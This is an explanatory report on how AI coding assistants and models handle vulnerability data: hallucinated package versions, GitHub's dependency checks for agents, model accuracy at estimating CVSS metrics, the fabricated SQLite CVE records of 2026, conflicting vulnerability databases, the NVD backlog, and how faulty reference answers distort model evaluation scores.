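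The sample alone can't explain a drop as large as 88.9% to 6.8%, since Nano was tested on the same components both times. But the drop doesn't show that Sonatype's product is better than a free registry lookup, which would also have listed the published versions. Sonatype also didn't report how Opus would have done with the tool. Even with the tool, Nano named a nonexistent version for about 27 components (6.8%), and Sonatype doesn't say whether Nano skipped the tool in those cases or ignored its answer.

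### What coding assistants check by default

GitHub now automatically checks new dependencies added by some coding agents against the GitHub Advisory Database. It began with its own Copilot agent, which edits a project and submits the result as a pull request (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). If the check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finishing.

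In June 2026, GitHub extended this check to Claude and OpenAI Codex when they work inside GitHub projects (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The check is free and on by default, but project administrators can turn it off (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

According to GitHub's documentation, the Copilot agent's check covers only new dependencies, and only malware and vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It can therefore miss a vulnerable package that was already in the project, or a new one whose worst flaw scores 6.6, as CVE-2021-44832 does. GitHub says its automatic checks had prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities by June 2026, but that figure also includes passwords and flaws in code the agents wrote. Singla and colleagues found that agents chose vulnerable versions in 2.46% of cases, but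 no one seems to have repeated the count since the check became common to see whether that rate has changed.

Developers who use an agent elsewhere can connect it to the same database. In May 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a tool that returns affected packages, their severity and recommended fixed versions. The developer has to enable it and then ask the agent to check, so it doesn't help people who never think of vulnerabilities. Copilot also has a security review command, described in GitHub's *Dedicated security review command now available in Copilot CLI* (2026), but the model does this review itself, without GitHub's dependency alerts. The command can flag a dependency with no pinned version, but that is a different task from finding a CVE in a pinned one.

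Ordinary chat answers may get no CVE check. When Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, its support channel replied in the first half of 2026 that there was "no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions". OpenAI may have changed its products since. The reply is consistent with the PinTrace results, in which a model had to choose versions without outside help.

### Judging severity from a description

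GitHub's check depends on severity ratings, and since April 2026 the NVD no longer supplies its own rating for every CVE. A model could estimate the missing ratings, but not just by copying from a record, because short descriptions often leave out details that the CVSS metrics depend on.

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs published since 2019 and asked for the eight metric values behind each score. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They left out the CVE numbers so that the models could not recall the published values. GPT-5 did best overall. The table compares GPT-5 with a rule that always gives the most common value.

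| What the metric measures | GPT-5 | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack works over a network | 87.96% | 72.65% |
| How complicated the attack is | 84.66% | 83.85% |
| Whether the attacker needs an account | 71.61% | 49.51% |
| Whether a victim has to do something | 88.95% | 63.26% |
| Whether the damage spreads to another component | 76.68% | 67.84% |
| Damage to confidentiality | 76.05% | 45.36% |
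| Damage to integrity | 78.10% | 37.30% |
| Damage to availability | 67.95% | 39.65% |

GPT-5 was good at recognizing network attacks and attacks that require the victim to do something, which descriptions tend to mention. On attack complexity, it barely beat the simple rule, and the other five models did worse than the rule. GPT-5 averaged 79% accuracy over the eight metrics, but a vector is correct only if all eight are. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would get the whole vector right for only about 15% of CVEs. The true figure is probably higher because errors tend to occur together.

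The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six were wrong about damage to availability for 28.7% of CVEs. Using further software to combine their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point over GPT-5 alone, which suggests that the descriptions lacked information that every model needed. Longer descriptions did not help. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study in which 68% of participants changed a rating when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the published score.

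In other cases, a model has the facts but misapplies the CVSS rules. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2023-1609, a flaw that lets an attacker store a script on a website and run it in other users' browsers. CVSS counts this as damage that spreads to another component. A general model answered that the damage did not spread, on the grounds that both parts belonged to the same application. Showing the model similar examples raised its correct answers on this metric from 11 to 59 out of 72 vulnerabilities.

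Models can also miscalculate the final score. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small model without special training wrote a score that matched its own metric values for 3.4% of CVEs. Using a calculator would have made the scores consistent with those values but, on average, further from the published scores, because so many of the values were wrong. On a sample of 2,000 CVEs, the model named the right severity level (low, medium, high or critical) 20.8% of the time. Training on earlier CVEs raised this to 69.6%, slightly better than the 65.3% reached by a much simpler method based on word frequencies.

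Another small trained model, described in *VLAI* (2025), rated the severity of recent vulnerabilities before they had an official score. Its ratings matched the later official level about 85% of the time, and most of its mistakes were off by one level. That is accurate enough to help an administrator decide which new vulnerabilities to read about first, but a one-level mistake between medium and high would change whether GitHub's check reports the flaw to the agent.

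## When the vulnerability records themselves are wrong

An assistant that finds the right record and reads it correctly can still give a false answer if the record is wrong. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 descriptions of software flaws, and the security company JFrog concluded that 54 of the flaws did not exist. By then, some of them had CVE numbers, NVD entries and critical severity scores.

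Brian Martin has collected vulnerability reports for volunteer and commercial databases since 1993. His *VDB Woes*, written as Jericho (2026), describes faults in the source material that range from typos to entirely false reports. Some records describe a real flaw but give the wrong range of affected versions or leave out the product or severity. Databases also contradict each other about the same CVE.

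### The invented SQLite flaws

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger's 2026 analysis for JFrog, examined six of the reports in depth. All six described use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, in SQLite, a database built into many programs. JFrog compiled the official SQLite releases and ran each report's sample attack under a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked, and some were so malformed that they never reached the supposedly faulty code.

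A failed attack doesn't prove that a flaw is absent, because the sample may just be badly written. The source code is better evidence:

- CVE-2026-51302 blamed a function that SQLite's developers added in mid-2025, long after the version named in the record, 3.41.
- CVE-2026-51296 cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in that version.
- CVE-2026-51303 supposedly had a fix in 3.51.3, but the file in question is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3.

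An assistant that read the last of these reports and named 3.51.3 as the fixed release would have been wrong, even though it repeated its source accurately.

JFrog also ran the reports through GPTZero, a program that tries to detect AI-written text, which flagged them as AI-generated. This is weaker evidence, since such programs make mistakes and people also use AI to write up real flaws. JFrog sells security tools and gives details for only six reports, so readers largely have to trust its total of 54. But others had reached similar conclusions before JFrog published on July 30. On July 28, Petr Khartskhaev, who handled Nair's (2026) report *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* for the Linux distribution Fedora, called two of the CVEs "completely bogus". The next day, SQLite's lead developer wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that a random sample had turned up no valid ones.

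### How the false records got through

MITRE assigned the CVE numbers. According to Berger, MITRE's public form does not verify who submits a report, and no later step requires anyone to reproduce the flaw. Hipp says MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, explains that organizations assigning numbers for other people's code mostly rely on an honor system because they often lack the money or equipment to check reports.

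The NVD then copied the records. NIST's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) shows the invented description on July 27, the day of publication, with no assessment by NIST's analysts. Berger reports that a critical rating soon appeared in the NVD and that CISA's team agreed with it.

Berger puts part of the blame on the slowdown at NIST, whose analysts checked new CVEs by hand until early 2024. But false records got through before the slowdown too. Tech Newsday's *Bogus security reports plague open-source projects* (2023) describes CVE-2020-21469, a supposed flaw in the database PostgreSQL with a severity score of 9.8. The report probably came from an automated tool that searched developers' notes for phrases such as "buffer overflow". The problem predates language models, though they have made false reports more convincing and easier to write.

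MITRE withdrew the SQLite records quickly once people complained. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency center, lists one of them in *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) as published on July 27 and rejected on July 31. Coopersmith writes that MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch. He notes that only some of the reports had been on the CVE website earlier that week, so it is unclear whether all 54 ever reached the NVD. If MITRE also rejected the one report of a real bug, that bug lost its CVE number.

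### What a coding agent might do with a false record

A coding agent told to fix CVE-2026-51302 would search for a function that isn't there. Berger warns that it might then write a patch for nonexistent code or make unnecessary changes. He gives no case in which this happened, but it is plausible because models readily relied on wrong descriptions in the tests by Fayyazi and colleagues.

Agents can also help expose false records. Hipp says that SUSE, a Linux company, ran many of the SQLite CVEs through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. He doesn't give the model version, the prompt or the number of CVEs, and nothing indicates that SUSE tested whether Claude would also reject records of real flaws. Still, an agent with the source code can easily check whether a function exists in a given version. It is more likely to do so when asked whether the record is true than when told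 to fix the flaw.

Berger says it is also a warning sign if the maintainers' security page doesn't mention the flaw, the record links to no code change, or the record's product fields are empty. Empty product fields are weak evidence by themselves, because records of apparently real flaws have them too.

### Wrong ranges and missing product data

CVE-2025-70873 is one such record. According to CIRCL (2026), its text describes a memory leak in SQLite "v3.51.1 and earlier" and links to a discussion and a code change on SQLite's site. But the fields for vendor, product and version contain only "n/a", so a scanner that compares those fields with an installed SQLite 3.50 would find no match. A language model has an advantage here because it could find the version in the text. A contributor to Hipp's forum thread complains that MITRE often leaves these fields empty.

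A range of affected versions can also be too wide, like OSV's for the OpenSSH flaw CVE-2023-28531 in Ubuntu. An assistant that applied that range correctly would wrongly tell the owner of an 8.4 package that it contains the flaw.

### Databases that disagree

After MITRE withdrew CVE-2026-51302, an assistant's answer about it depended on which source it checked. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) still described the flaw as real the day after the withdrawal. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), a page on a website that republishes CVE data, showed the withdrawal notice next to a critical score. The table also includes the two scores Berger saw at Red Hat, another Linux company.

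| Database | Date | Entry for CVE-2026-51302 |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | July 27 | Invented description, no score from NIST |
| Red Hat | July 29 | 10.0 |
| Red Hat | July 30 | 7.6 |
| OSV | August 1 | 7.5, SQLite 3.41.0 affected, no withdrawal notice |
| OpenCVE | After the rejection | Withdrawal notice and a score of 10.0 |

NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity center, also issued an advisory for this CVE, with a wildcard in place of a SQLite version. For another of the false records, CVE-2026-51297, CIRCL's page lists Red Hat's severity rating as "None" and SUSE's as "important". SUSE's rating dates from hours after the rejection and is marked "interim", so the company may have corrected it later.

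Even a corrected page can mislead an assistant that reads only part of it. Red Hat's page *CVE-2026-51300* still begins with the invented description, and the statement that the CVE is fictitious comes below it. A search system that splits pages into passages could return the description without that statement. The CVE record is safer to consult because MITRE replaced the description with a notice that begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD".

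Two databases can also disagree without either being wrong. Ubuntu rated the OpenSSH flaw low priority, for example, although the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. An assistant that reports only one of these ratings should name its source.

### How complete the NVD is

Under its April 2026 policy, NIST aims to analyze known exploited flaws, one of its priority groups, within one business day (MeriTalk, 2026). Users can email NIST to request analysis of CVEs outside those groups. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*, analysts now revisit a changed record only if they know the change materially affects their data. The severity or product list in an older entry may therefore no longer match the rest of the record.

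The database's totals are easy to misread. On his blog, Jericho (2026) recorded 123,755 of 344,738 CVEs as "Not Scheduled" on the day the policy changed. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026), he reports that the number had fallen to 46,788 by May 7 and asks where the other 76,967 went.

NIST's announcement suggests an answer. The day before the change, 94,546 CVEs had the status "Deferred". NIST had given most of them that label in 2025 because they were published before 2018 and it did not plan to update their data. In April it said it would move them in batches to "Modified After Enrichment", a status for CVEs its analysts had already processed. The other 29,209 CVEs in the April total closely match the drop in the number awaiting analysis. The May total, roughly 13% of the database, is therefore a better estimate of how many CVEs NIST had set aside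 than the April total, which was more than a third.

The gaps are much larger among new CVEs. Bos (*Two Months In*, 2026) counted what had happened to those published between April 15 and June 15.

| Group | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published and not rejected | 13,441 | 100% |
| Selected by NIST for analysis | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analyzed | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given NIST's standard product names | 6,755 | 50% |
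| Given a CVSS vector by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

Bos works for a company that sells the missing data, and CVEs from the last days of the period had little time to get through the queue. The share with a vector is also low partly because NIST decided not to repeat scores that the numbering authority has supplied. But the counts show that NIST still selected a majority of new CVEs, contrary to what Martin had understood from its announcement.

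In those two months, NIST analyzed about 110 of the new CVEs a day. No one seems to have published a similar count for late 2026, but if NIST kept to that pace in the autumn, when about 540 CVEs a day came out, it would have covered only about a fifth of them. Since June, the NVD has also carried the list of affected products from the CVE record, which helps only when the authority filled that list in.

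Sonatype reports that 65% of open-source CVEs lack an NVD severity score. This is hard to confirm because nobody else seems to have counted open-source CVEs separately. The figure would be too high for all CVEs published in 2025. The Record, citing the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), reports a backlog of more than 27,000 CVEs at the end of that year. That is about 56% of the 48,150 CVEs published in 2025, and part of the backlog was older. Bos found that 80% of CVEs published since April 2026 had no vector from NIST, so 65% would be too low for that period. Many of the CVEs without a NIST vector still have a severity score on their NVD page, because the NVD also displays scores from other organizations.

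### Identifiers that automated services make up

Some false CVE information isn't based on any record. *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, an undated post by Jericho, criticizes automated services that post invented CVE numbers on Twitter. It names Transilience, which advertises AI agents for cyber defense, and Fletch AI, which the security company F5 acquired. Another account, UNDERCODE NEWS, advertised "AI-Powered Analysis and Fact Checking" but announced a serious flaw in the Apache web server under a bogus CVE number. Jericho says he repeatedly pointed out such errors and the services did not reply.

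He gives examples rather than a rate, and he has worked on a commercial database that competes with cheaper automated ones. The examples still matter because an assistant that searches the web may find such a post and treat it as confirmation that the number is real.

### What faulty records do to test scores

Researchers usually grade models against these same databases, so an error in a record leads them to mark correct answers wrong and accept answers that repeat the error.

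Suppose a test has 100 questions about affected versions, and 10 of the reference answers are wrong. One assistant examines the source code, while another copies the database record whenever it finds one.

| | Assistant that examines code | Assistant that copies records |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 questions with sound references | 76 | 80 |
| Right on the 10 questions with faulty references | 9 | 0 |
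| Repeats the faulty reference | 0 | 10 |
| Answers that are really right | 85 | 80 |
| Score on the test | 76 | 90 |

The first assistant is really 5 points better, but the test puts it 14 points behind. In general,

score = T − c + e

When a reference is faulty, graders mark a correct answer wrong and give credit to a model that repeats the error. With 10 faulty references, a score can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, and the gap between two models by up to 20. The distortion is worst when a model looks up its answers in the same database the graders use.

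Until April 28, 2026, about 4,500 CVEs in the NVD had the wrong numerical CVSS 4.0 score, NIST found. They made up 19% of the CVEs with such a score, and nearly all the wrong scores were too high. If a test had used the NVD as its answer key, a model that calculated scores correctly from the metrics would have failed roughly 19 of 100 randomly chosen questions. A model that copied the NVD would have passed them all.

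Missing data also distorts scores. The product fields of CVE-2025-70873 are empty, so graders who rely on them would count a false alarm against a model that correctly lists this CVE for SQLite 3.50. If graders instead leave out every CVE that NIST has not analyzed, the test overrepresents exploited flaws and widely used software. Training data probably covers those more thoroughly, so the scores would overstate how accurate models are on CVEs in general.

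Wrong dates could also affect tests that compare CVEs from before and after a model's training cutoff. MITRE has acknowledged inaccurate publication times in 87% of its recent CVE records, according to Gooding (2026). An error of several weeks could put a CVE in the wrong group, though one of a few hours would hardly matter.

Invented flaws are probably too rare to affect most averages. Even if all 54 had become CVE records, they would be about one in 1,800 of the records published in 2026 by mid-November. Wrong version ranges are likely to matter more in tests about versions, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how common they are across the databases.

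NIST may soon use AI to fill in more of the missing data. It held a webinar in September on an AI agent for this work (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026), and TechInformed reports that NIST asked the public which tasks should remain under human review. Researchers who grade models against such data will need to know which entries a person has checked. Otherwise, they may only be measuring how often one model agrees with another.
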